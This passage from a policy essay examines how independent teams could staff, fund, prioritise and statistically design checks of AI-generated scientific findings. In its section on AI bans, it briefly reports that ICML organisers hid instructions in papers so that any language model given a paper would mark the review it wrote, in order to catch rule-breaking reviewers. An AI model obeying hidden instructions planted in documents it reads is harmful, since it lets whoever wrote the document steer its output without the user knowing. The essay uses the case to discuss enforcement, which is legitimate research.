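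Nobody appears to have measured how often a checker misses the same research faults as the model that produced a finding. The 0.6 in the calculation is only an illustration. The true figure could be low for arithmetic slips, which a model may make in one run and catch in the next, and much higher for gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing that two metals can share positions in a crystal.

### Who should do what

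Agents should try to reproduce every finding that comes with code and data, because they perform best at this task and mistakes in it are easiest to spot. They can also run all 60 versions of an analysis, compare a dataset with the public archive, and search long logs for abandoned hypotheses. The team should give each agent a fixed target and use models from at least two companies other than the producer's. Ordinary software should do every check it can, because programs such as Lean's kernel don't share a language model's blind spots.

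People should list other possible explanations for the result before they see the agents' suggestions. In the 2024 experiment, the teams that worked without ChatGPT found the most major errors. Working without the agents at first preserves whatever caused that advantage, and the team can still add the agents' ideas afterwards. People should also confirm every alleged fault before the team publishes it, as the ICML organisers did with refutations.

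A team that reviews only the findings its agents flag will not learn what the agents missed. Specialists should therefore also thoroughly examine a random sample of the findings the agents passed. If they find serious faults in five of 50, about 10% of the other passed findings probably have serious faults too, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 22%.

A new experiment could justify giving agents more of the work. The organisers would take AI-generated findings that specialists believe to be sound, plant a serious error in half of them, and give them all to current agents and to experts working without AI. Some agents would use the producer's model, and others would use different models. The organisers would count the errors each group missed, the sound findings it wrongly rejected, and the errors that both the agents and the producer's model had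 overlooked.

If the agents found as many serious errors as the experts, with few false alarms and little overlap with the producer's model, the team could reserve its specialists for disputes and random samples. The team should spend more on people, however cheap the agents became, if the experts kept finding errors that all the agents missed. The organisers would have to keep the planted errors secret and repeat the trial with each new generation of models, since results from 2024 are already a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

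## Who would staff the teams, and how would they keep their unassisted skill?

A team testing the invented finding about the gene and the drug would need a cancer biologist, a statistician who can program, an experimenter who can grow the cells and switch off the gene, and a manager to deal with the producer. The biologist is the one most likely to ask about the leukaemias. The statistician looks for leakage and supervises any AI agents that rerun the code. The experimenter has to recognise unhealthy cells, because an experiment on dying cells provides no evidence about the drug. The manager requests files, keeps everyone to the registered plan and answers the producer's objections. One person could do two of these jobs, but the manager shouldn't be the person who raised the objection in dispute.

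To check a proof, a team needs a mathematician who can follow the argument instead of an experimenter, and its programmer has to know Lean. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Kevin Buzzard pointed out at a symposium in spring 2026 that much mathematics is missing from the formal libraries, so an AI system may have to write its own definitions and may get them wrong.

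Some proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. According to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 250,000 pages. At 20 pages per working day, one person would need about 50 years to read it. A team checking such a proof would need someone good at finding the few steps that the rest depends on.

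In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, the philosopher Felipe Romero lists other skills that professional checkers of laboratory research should have. They should be able to spot confounds (other factors that could explain a result), judge how widely a finding applies, improve an existing experimental protocol and combine the results of many studies. He thinks they would need much the same doctoral training as researchers who make discoveries, but that their employers would reward them for different things.

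### How existing projects recruit

Replication projects have mostly attracted people by offering co-authorship, fees or an interesting day's work. The Institute for Replication gave co-authorship to everyone in its 2024 experiment with ChatGPT. Co-authorship costs almost nothing and appeals to young researchers who need publications, but a tenth paper with a hundred authors adds little to a CV. Fees suit short jobs. First Proof paid its graders for two days at Harvard, and ERROR pays by the paper but has still struggled to find suitable reviewers. The project to check the ICML papers drew 1,221 volunteers, who chose papers they liked.

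These methods can bring in many people for a short time, but they are less likely to produce someone who will take on a dull or unpleasant case and still be available three months later, when the producer's lawyers reply. Romero (2019), in *The Division of Replication Labor*, argues that replication is neglected partly because nobody is explicitly responsible for it. In his view, grants alone wouldn't solve this because researchers could still choose other work, and they will if their careers depend on new discoveries.

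A permanent team therefore needs some salaried staff. The manager, the statistician and the Lean specialist are the obvious choices, because their skills apply from one finding to the next. No team could employ an expert in every field, since OpenAI's October release alone covered most of mathematics. A team would do better to keep a list of specialists who have already agreed to terms and declared their conflicts of interest, and pay them when a finding in their area comes up.

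### Why a good scientist might turn the job down

Scientists get most of their credit for being first to a result, so they get less for replicating one. Romero cites a study by Makel and colleagues, which found that 52.9% of psychology replications included some of the original researchers. Those researchers had a reason to do the work that outsiders mostly lacked. They were also more likely than outsiders to confirm the result.

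Outsiders may also make enemies of the researchers whose work they check. FHI 360's *How to conduct a replication study* describes a widespread fear that replicators set out to prove a study wrong. Romero thinks researchers see failed replications as hostile partly because replications are so rare. If every important finding were replicated, a check would feel less like an accusation. That seems plausible, but it wouldn't help the first people to take the job, because replications would still be rare when they started.

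AI labs can offer better prospects. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, advertised on the science jobs site jobRxiv for molecular biologists to work with an AI lab's team at $70 to $105 an hour. A postdoctoral post in immunology at the University of North Carolina, listed on the same site, paid $63,000 to $65,000 a year, or roughly $30 an hour. The Mercor work is part-time and on contract, so the hourly rates overstate its advantage, but a checking team that paid postdoctoral wages would have trouble competing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team just after he received a Fields Medal in July 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse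 them*.

Many younger mathematicians are thinking of leaving too. Researchers at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in the autumn of 2026. About 70% said that since mid-July they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics, and 9% said more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's Hindi report on the same survey, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, adds that 76.5% felt less desire to struggle with hard problems and 54.8% disliked using AI in their research.

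The survey answers suggest that a checking team could recruit well now, though people may not act on what they tell a survey, especially one taken a few weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Some of these mathematicians might welcome a steady job that requires them to think without AI. The longer-term prospect is worse, because a team hiring in 2036 will need people who spent the intervening years learning a field in depth.

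Mathematicians may not want to spend their time on AI labs' results. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that 25 leading mathematicians argued in an open letter in September 2026 that AI-conceived ideas would "never become fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them. They also complained that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up. A salary would make the work more attractive, as would the freedom to reject manuscripts that their producers haven't made readable.

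### Credit and posts for checkers

Romero proposes that universities create professorships whose main duty is checking other people's findings. Promotion committees would give originality less weight and judge whether the professor had chosen important findings and tested them well, regardless of whether the findings replicated. At the time, no university had tried this for professors, although a few doctoral students had posts devoted mainly to replication. He had laboratory-based social science in mind and says other fields would need different arrangements.

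Harvard CMSA's report on an October 2026 summit of mathematicians at Harvard recommends that departments move away from valuing the first proof of a result above everything else, especially when an AI system could produce that proof with little human effort. The report says that turning a correct but unreadable AI proof into one that people can follow should count as an important contribution, as should writing formal proofs and maintaining shared libraries of them. It asks departments to include these contributions in their criteria for admissions, hiring and promotion, and suggests that papers by large groups could name each person's role, such as "validation".

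The summit also recommended giving mathematicians credit for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI-generated work, and keeping open ways to contribute to mathematics that don't depend on AI tools. Giving credit would help preserve unassisted expertise, since a student who spends two years on a problem that an AI system then solves in an afternoon would still get credit for the work.

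These proposals come from 32 people, and departments may ignore them. Their list of contributions that deserve credit also favours constructive work. It includes formalization and community leadership but doesn't mention showing that someone else's proof is wrong. A mathematician who spent a year finding a fatal gap in a 166-page paper would have to present that work as validation or as a service to the community. Departments could instead treat a replication team's published report as a research paper, with named authors, whatever its verdict.

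Few jobs have followed so far. Birkbeck, University of London's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant* (2025) advertised a 14-month post on a project called Making Replications Count, but the work was to study why researchers don't take up replication. King's College Cambridge's *Two stipendiary Research Fellowship positions on the theme of Replication* (2026) invited scholars in the arts, humanities and social sciences who were interested in replication as a subject. Neither employer was hiring people to check findings. Replication Research (2026), a journal for replication studies, has started a mentorship programme, which may help beginners but isn't a career. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Simons Foundation promised mathematicians $15 million in money and resources in October 2026, partly to help them evaluate AI results. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help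 Mathematicians* (2026) lists workshops, conferences and special programmes among the uses, but doesn't mention permanent posts.

### Three ways to work without AI

Some of the most direct evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI system to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. No comparable study of scientists judging research seems to exist. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told a reporter that he saw a chance of human expertise in mathematics being "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer,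 2026), but this is a fear about the future.

The strictest way for a team to protect its independence and skill is to ban AI. People who work without it can't acquire the blind spots of the producer's model, and they get constant practice. But a complete ban would severely limit what the team could check, because nobody can read 130 billion tokens of logs. The team would also lose the help of AI systems that are good at catching arithmetic slips tired people miss.

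A ban is also hard to enforce. The ICML conference let its 2026 reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected the 497 papers connected to them. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that made a language model add telltale signs to any review it wrote, according to Library Learning Space (2026). This method catches only people who give the file to an AI system, so more reviewers may have cheated by describing the argument to a chatbot in their own words. A team that needs work done without AI should have people do it in a supervised room, in sessions short enough that participants don't mind.

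A less demanding option is to let people use AI only after they have recorded their own judgement. The biologist spends an afternoon with the gene finding, writes down every weakness she can see, and estimates the probability that the claim will survive. She then locks the file and opens the AI's list. The team keeps her judgements from before and after she sees the list, so it can later work out whether the AI's advice made them better or worse. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best. The experiment used a nutrition task, which is very different from checking a proof.

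This takes a few extra hours per finding. The main risk is that people stop taking the first judgement seriously because they know help is coming. Scoring that judgement separately would discourage this. So would a test that the mathematician Terence Tao has proposed for AI-generated proofs, in which somebody gives a talk about the proof and takes questions. If a team member had to give such a talk about a finding at a blackboard before she saw any AI's comments, her colleagues would soon notice whether she had understood it.

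The most informative option is to have two groups examine the same finding separately, one with AI and one without. Any serious fault that only the unassisted group finds is one the team would otherwise have missed. In the Institute for Replication's experiment, the unassisted teams found many more major errors, but that experiment used models from 2024. A team that kept running this comparison would know whether the result still held. It should assign people to the groups at random each time, because those who choose to work without AI might be more experienced.

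Using two groups doubles the labour cost of checking a finding, so doing this for a random tenth of findings raises the team's total labour costs by only about 10%. A sensible policy would require a recorded first judgement on every finding, and two groups for the random tenth and for any finding on which lives or large sums of money depend.

### Measuring unassisted skill with seeded errors

Seeded errors can measure how good a team's people are, which none of these rules does. An examiner from outside the team could take 40 passages from findings that specialists have already checked thoroughly, and plant one serious fault in each of 20 of them. The fault might be data leakage, or a proof's use of a theorem whose conditions don't hold. A team member would then check all 40 passages without AI.

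The 20 sound passages are included to count false objections, because someone who objects to everything would catch every fault. The material should also be unpublished so that nobody can look up the correct version. For the first round of First Proof, which tested AI systems, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, and kept the solutions encrypted until the AI companies had made their attempts, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). The same kind of material would work for testing people.

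Suppose she catches 13 of the 20 faults, or 65%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%, so she might usually miss more than half of such faults, or only about one in seven. Catching 130 of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 58% to 72%. But at two hours a passage, the larger test would take 800 hours, almost half a working year, while the smaller one takes 80.

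Detecting a decline in her skill is even harder. If she catches 10 of 20 faults the following year, her score has fallen from 65% to 50%, but someone whose ability hadn't changed would see a drop at least that large about one time in five. The team can detect a decline much more reliably across its members as a group. If ten people each look for a different set of 20 faults, the same fall in their combined score would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The examiner would need to draw both years' faults at random from one large collection, since otherwise the second test might be harder.

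To find out whether AI is causing a decline in unassisted skill, the team could randomly assign some members to use AI freely for six months and others to use it rarely, then test both groups without it. Nobody seems to have done this with scientists who check research.

People who know they are being tested read more slowly, skip less and suspect every line. They also know that the passages contain faults, which makes faults easier to find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A checker who catches 65% of faults in an announced test may therefore catch fewer in routine work.

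The team can deal with this by hiding some faults in ordinary work. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Members should know about the tests and agree to them when they join, but not know when they will happen. The uncertainty also keeps them alert. But hidden tests take much longer to produce a score. If one assignment in 20 contains a planted fault, a member has to complete 400 assignments to face 20 faults.

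Both kinds of test are worth running because they measure different things. Someone who catches 80% of the faults in an announced test but 50% of the hidden ones still has the skill but isn't always using it, so she may need fewer assignments or more time for each. Someone who does badly in both may need retraining. The examiner must keep a sealed list of the hidden faults and remove them before any report reaches the producer, because a team that publicly accused an AI lab of a mistake the team itself had planted would have trouble regaining trust.

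### Full-time or on rotation?

A full-time checker gets better at checking as she learns where leakage tends to go unnoticed and how producers respond to bad news. She also doesn't need a job from anyone she has criticised. But after ten years away from research, a cancer biologist may not know which methods her field has abandoned or which assumptions people have started to doubt. Her seeded-error scores might stay high anyway if the examiner kept planting the kinds of fault she had learned to look for.

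A researcher who joins for two or three years brings current knowledge and takes back a habit of checking, but having to return gives her a reason to be lenient. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, describe how, after an eminent life scientist dies young, the star's collaborators contribute less to the field and outsiders contribute noticeably more. One explanation is that outsiders hesitate to challenge powerful people who are still living. A checker who will soon need grants and references from such people has the same reason to go easy on their findings, or on those of an AI lab they advise.

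Romero compares hybrid posts, in which a scientist both checks findings and does her own research, with posts devoted entirely to checking. He prefers the dedicated posts in principle, because a hybrid researcher still depends on the ordinary reward system and may have a stake in the answer. He accepts that universities would find hybrid posts easier to introduce.

Duede and Evans also argue that as scientists come to share methods, data and collaborators, they trust one another more, but their agreement is weaker evidence. They were writing about science in general, but a permanent staff who trained together and use the same tools would have the same problem. Rotation helps only if the newcomers have different backgrounds, so the team should sometimes bring in someone from a neighbouring field, even though that person will need longer to understand the finding.

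The best compromise is probably a permanent core of managers, statisticians and programmers, with subject experts who rotate. With six experts on three-year terms and two leaving each year, at least four would always have a year's experience. Flexible leave and joint appointments, which the Harvard summit called for, would let a professor join without giving up her post. She shouldn't judge findings that compete with her own work, and the team would need limits on staff moving to and from AI labs. During her term she could spend a day a week on unrelated research, some of it without AI. That would keep her a working scientist, though it would bring back a little of the conflict of interest that worries Romero.

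## How much can be checked, and which findings should come first?

How many findings a team can check depends mostly on the type of check. With $1 million, a team could repeat about 19 laboratory experiments in cancer biology or pay specialists to referee about 800 short proofs. If Brodeur and Barbarioli's untested budget for automated checking is right, the team could instead rerun the code of about 1,500 papers. AI systems can produce findings faster than a team can check them, so the team has to choose which to check. It also needs some influence over the quality of the findings it doesn't check.

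### What checks cost

Laboratory experiments are the slowest and most expensive checks. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) put the cost of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology at about $53,000 per experiment. The process took an average of 197 weeks, or nearly four years. The experiments took only 90 of those weeks. The team spent 61 weeks beforehand designing the replication, getting the plan through peer review and preparing the laboratory, and 46 weeks afterwards on analysis, writing and a second review.

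Legal paperwork caused some of the delay. One research group agreed to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA for putting a gene into cells, but the legal agreement still wasn't final more than a year later, so the replication team made the plasmid itself. Another experiment needed at least 80% of a batch of tumour cells to carry an added gene. Repeated attempts fell short, even with advice from the original researchers, and the team gave up as costs rose. It had spent the money without testing the claim, so a laboratory budget has to allow for unfinished experiments.

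SCORE also took much longer than its organisers expected. According to the Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019), they planned to replicate or reproduce up to 300 papers and finish the first phase by June 2020, almost six years before the main results came out. HigherGov's *Cooperative Agreement N660011924015*, an entry in a database of US government grants, lists $6.76 million from DARPA for the centre's part of the work. That is about $41,000 for each of the 164 replicated papers, but the money also paid for reproduction tests and a large database of claims.

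Checks that need only a reader or a computer cost far less. ERROR pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper before any bonus, and estimates for rerunning an economics paper's code range from $365 to $750.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of what it costs to referee a proof. Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 AI-written proofs of at most 12 pages, with two or three referees on each. That makes 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per proof. At an assumed $100 an hour, refereeing each proof would cost about $1,200. The referees often found that a proof covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Referees need time to look up such citations.

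At the same pace, checking the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof would take at least 21 expert-days. It would probably take much longer, because the steps of a long proof depend on one another and because people had already solved all the First Proof problems.

A formal proof saves much of this reading but takes money and experts' time to produce. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes translating the proof of a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes into Lean. The project spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and rented servers, not counting the time of the mathematicians and engineers who directed it.

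Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the producer claims. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured this task for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. People needed to read only 0.26% of the Lean code, but that part contained 218 definitions that OpenAI had written specially rather than taken from the standard library. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long and can be read in an afternoon, but Kallel and El Louadi think that judging it would take days, and that very few people know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's construction didn't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and the dispute was still open four weeks later.

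Checking went more smoothly for OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had verified themselves. They must have started work before then. A producer can arrange early checking for any result it considers important, but an independent team is still needed because the producer chooses whom to show the result.

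### How fast do findings arrive?

*Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) reports 14 AI-generated proofs that took less than 36 hours of computing and cost about $600 in total. That is about $43 per proof, or about one-thirtieth of the estimated cost of refereeing a proof for First Proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a higher cost of over $200 per attempted problem. The system produced proofs for 27 problems supplied by researchers, and six of them had received no feedback when its developers wrote their paper.

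Kallel and El Louadi describe the mismatch with two ratios. The number of claims a company can produce is its budget divided by the cost per claim. The number specialists can audit is their available hours divided by the hours per audit. OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 for each problem in its August release. At that price, $1 million would buy 500 claims in one branch of mathematics. If ten people in the branch could audit them, each had five days a year to spare, and an audit took three days, they could audit about 17 a year.

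Refereeing all 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release would take about 570 expert-days, or roughly two and a half working years for one person, if each family took as long as one First Proof solution. That estimate is optimistic because some families contain several manuscripts, but the work is still feasible because mathematics has many thousands of researchers. The hard part is finding the two or three who know each subject and persuading them to set aside their own work. Checking laboratory findings would also be expensive. Running one $53,000 experiment for each of 372 findings would cost nearly $20 million.

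Human researchers already publish more than anyone can check. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* puts the number of scientific publications worldwide at over 10 million in 2024, up from just under 4 million in 2000.

### What does one check tell us?

Suppose that 80 of 100 findings are sound and 20 are faulty, and that a check catches 70% of faulty findings but wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. It will fail 14 faulty findings and 4 sound ones, and pass 76 sound findings and 6 faulty ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that a finding is sound from 80% to about 93% (76 of 82), and a failure raises the chance that it is faulty from 20% to about 78% (14 of 18).

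In general, let *b* be the share of findings that are sound beforehand (the base rate), *s* the share of faulty findings that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound findings that it wrongly fails. Then:

chance that a passed finding is sound = *b* × (1 − *f*) / [*b* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*)]

chance that a failed finding is faulty = (1 − *b*) × *s* / [(1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *f*]

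The same check means very different things at different base rates:

| Sound beforehand | Sound, if it passes | Faulty, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 42% |
| 80% | 93% | 78% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 20% | 44% | 98% |

When 95% of findings are sound, a finding that fails a check has only a 42% chance of being faulty, so a team should repeat the check before it accuses anyone. If a second, independent check also fails, that chance rises to 91%. When only 20% of findings are sound, a finding that passes one check has a 44% chance of being sound, and passing a second raises that to 71%. These gains depend on the second checker not making the same mistakes as the first.

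Base rates for AI-generated proofs vary widely. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 refereed proofs from First Proof's second round, excluding one system that made many errors, and 13 of the 16 were flawed. By contrast, a specialist confirmed all 14 of the $43 proofs. The First Proof systems attempted every problem in a set the organisers had chosen to be hard, while the 14 proofs were the ones that their system's own checker had accepted. A team should therefore estimate a separate base rate for each producer and type of finding.

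The base rate also determines whether an automatic filter is worthwhile. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter that looks for possible errors in a proof and then confirms them in a separate step, so that it seldom rejects a valid proof. Suppose a filter has the same error rates as the check above. If 80 of 100 proofs were faulty, it would remove 56 faulty proofs and one valid one, leaving the experts with 43 to read. If only five of the 100 were faulty, it would remove three or four of those and about five valid ones. The experts would still have more than 90 proofs to read, and the filter would have removed more valid proofs than faulty ones.

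### Can anyone predict which findings will fail?

A team could find more faults with the same money if it knew which findings were most likely to have them. SCORE tried several ways to predict replication results. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on whether a study replicated, and the organisers used the prices as forecasts. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined the members' estimates. By each method's best measure, the markets were right 78% of the time and the groups 76%, according to the Center for Open Science. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

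Those figures slightly overstate accuracy because they use the best of several measures. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, which covers only 37 replications, gives 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. Earlier results were similar. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four older forecasting projects and found that markets had correctly predicted 73% of 103 replications.

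The forecasters may not need much experience. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and more experienced participants judged 100 claims from early research on COVID-19, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly. A team might therefore be able to use beginners to sort findings, at least in fields where they can understand the claims. But in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) conclude that predictions are far from perfect and that replicating a study is much more informative.

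Machines have been worse than people at predicting replication, though they are improving. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that SCORE's three AI systems couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a competition to see whether others could do better. In the first round, none of the 10 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, but only 8 of 15 did in the third.

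The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* also compares the fifth of claims the teams rated highest with the fifth they rated lowest. In the second round, about 78% of the highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-rated. In the third round, the figures were 61% and 29%. That round covered only 41 claims, and the analysis used each team's best entry, which nobody could have identified beforehand.

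Even a mediocre forecast can help a team decide where to start. In the third round, 54% of all the claims failed to replicate, compared with 71% of the lowest-rated ones, so 100 replications of the lowest-rated claims would have found about 17 more failures than 100 chosen at random. But 39% of the highest-rated claims failed too, so the ratings can't replace the replications. All of these tests used social or health research done by people. A producer could game a public algorithm by rewriting each paper until it got a good rating.

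### Which findings should come first?

One option is to start with the findings that would do the most harm if wrong. Errington and colleagues argue that only a small portion of research has much influence on later work, so a modest amount of replication could help a great deal if it focused on that portion. According to The New York Times, the US National Institutes of Health plans a similar approach, in which it will identify key ideas in different fields and award grants to replicate them.

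Checking the most doubtful findings first would expose more faults per check, but many of those faults wouldn't matter much. Suppose the invented finding about the gene and the drug has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a hospital is about to spend $5 million on a trial based on it. A check that catches 70% of faults would save an average of $350,000 (0.1 × 0.7 × $5 million). There is also a 4.5% chance that the check wrongly fails a sound finding. If abandoning a good treatment costs $1 million, this reduces the benefit by $45,000. Subtracting the experiment's $53,000 cost leaves a net benefit of about $250,000.

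Now suppose that a claim about an obscure enzyme has a 60% chance of being wrong, but only one laboratory plans to follow it up, at a cost of $100,000. Checking it with an experiment would save $42,000 on average, which is less than the experiment costs. A cheaper check could still be worthwhile. If rerunning the code cost $667 and caught only 20% of faults, it would save $12,000 on average.

So a team should weigh both the chance that a finding is wrong and the harm that acting on it would then cause, and spend more on checks when more is at stake. It should also consider whether anyone else will check the finding. Specialists began studying the Navier–Stokes proof without being asked, so a team might achieve more by checking an equally consequential drug study that nobody else can afford to repeat.

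To learn how often a producer is wrong overall, the team needs a random sample, and it has to correct for its own mistakes. In the example with 80 sound findings out of 100, the check failed 18, although 20 were faulty. The team can recover the true rate with this formula:

share that is faulty = (share that fails − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20. If only 5% of findings had failed, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would explain those failures. The team can measure *s* and *f* with seeded errors. It also needs a reasonably large sample. If 11 of 60 randomly chosen findings failed, the true share of faulty findings could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 39%.

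A weighted random sample combines these aims. Suppose a company releases 20 consequential findings and 200 minor ones, and the team can run only 20 checks. It picks ten findings at random from each group. If one consequential finding and three minor ones fail, the team counts the consequential failure as two, because it checked half of that group, and each minor failure as 20, because it checked one in 20. That gives an estimate of 2 + 60 = 62 failures among all 220 findings, or 28%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 4 out of 20, or 20%. An estimate from so few checks is very rough, but every finding had a chance of being picked, and the consequential ones were ten times as likely to be picked as the minor ones.

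### When would audits make producers more careful?

Random checks can also improve findings that the team never examines, if producers do more checking of their own because they might be audited. Suppose that skipping its own checks on a finding saves a company an amount *c* and raises the chance of a fault by *d*. The team audits a share *q* of findings and catches a share *s* of the faults in them. If it exposes a fault, the company loses *L*. Skipping the checks then costs the company an average of *q* × *s* × *d* × *L*, so it doesn't pay when:

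*q* × *s* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the company's own checks cost $10,000 per finding and exposure costs it $500,000, so *c* is 1 and *L* is 50 in units of $10,000. If skipping the checks raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 30%, *d* is 0.2. With *s* at 0.7, the team needs to audit slightly more than one finding in seven (1 / (0.7 × 0.2 × 50) = 14%). For OpenAI's October release, that would be about 53 of the 372 families, which would take about 80 expert-days at First Proof's pace.

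The required share rises quickly when the company has less to lose:

| Loss from exposure | Share the team must audit |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | 14% |
| $200,000 | 36% |
| $100,000 | 71% |
| $50,000 | no share is enough |

If exposure costs a company less than about $71,000, skipping the checks pays even when the team audits everything. Exposure could easily cost that little. A company that calls its manuscripts raw research data, as OpenAI did, may lose very little when one of them turns out to be wrong. A start-up that expects to raise money next month may not care about a report that arrives in four years, which is how long a replication in cancer biology can take. Companies are more likely to worry about checks that a team can finish within weeks.

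The calculation assumes that the company knows roughly what these numbers are, can't predict which findings the team will pick, and tries to maximise its average profit. It also assumes that a company can't escape an audit by withholding its files. False alarms weaken the incentive, because they punish careful companies too. If the team wrongly fails 5% of sound findings and each false alarm costs the company as much as a real fault, the team has to audit 15% of findings instead of 14%. At a false-alarm rate of 35%, it would have to audit 29%.

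There are no published estimates of *c*, *d* or *L* for an AI lab, and no direct evidence that audits would change how one behaves. The nearest evidence comes from other settings. In 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending, as estimated by independent engineers, by eight percentage points. A good deal of money still went missing even when an audit was certain.

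A team can raise a small *L*. It could publish each company's estimated fault rate, so that one bad result affects how people see the whole release. It could also audit half of a company's findings, instead of one in seven, for a year after a serious failure. Both would give the company more to lose from a single exposed fault. They would also make a false alarm more damaging, so the team should confirm a failure with a second check before doing either.

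## Who would pay, and how could the teams stay independent of AI labs?

Random audits put pressure on an AI lab only if the lab can't choose the auditors, set their pay or stop them from publishing. This is hard to arrange, because the labs have plenty of money and also control the models, the logs and many of the jobs an auditor might want next.

### Who could pay?

Governments have paid for some of the largest replication projects. DARPA funded SCORE as a single project, not a permanent service. The Dutch Research Council set aside €3 million for replication grants in a pilot that began in 2016. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme in which contract laboratories repeat experiments for grant holders who volunteer their own findings, and by 2026 it was planning grants to replicate key ideas in each field. A voluntary programme would be a weak check on AI labs,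 since they could offer only the findings they were sure of.

Public money doesn't depend on any company's goodwill, but it brings political pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to follow "gold standard science", which included reproducibility. Many scientists objected that the order let political appointees decide which research met the standard. A government that wants its AI industry to beat a foreign one might also not want the teams to report that a celebrated discovery was wrong. Politicians would have fewer chances to interfere if a research council awarded the money for five years or more at a time.

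Universities have less to spend. The University of Bern funds ERROR until January 2028, but most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, so few universities would pay for anything much larger. Some also take money from AI labs. In March 2025 OpenAI promised a group of 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models.

Foundations can act faster than governments, and one, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, paid for the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. But foundations change their priorities, and some have links to AI labs. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of research on AI risk, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

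Journals already pay for some checks. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose staff rerun the code behind accepted papers. But these checks don't cover findings that AI labs post on their own websites.

The AI labs could also pay, which seems fair because they create the extra work and profit when people believe their results. But the Leiden Declaration warned that they have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do (Geo News, 2026), so no lab should pay its own checkers directly. Its drafters also worried that companies choose problems that show off their models, and Scientific American reports that they saw independent funding as a way for mathematicians to keep a say in their field.

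The usual answer is a common fund. Since 1980, the US car industry has helped to fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The institute gets about half of its core money from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines. In the 1990s, industry groups questioned two large studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned outside researchers to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they reported that they had reproduced the original results and that alternative analyses didn't change them much. So an organisation can confirm a finding that its corporate funders would have liked to see refuted, at least when a government provides half of the money.

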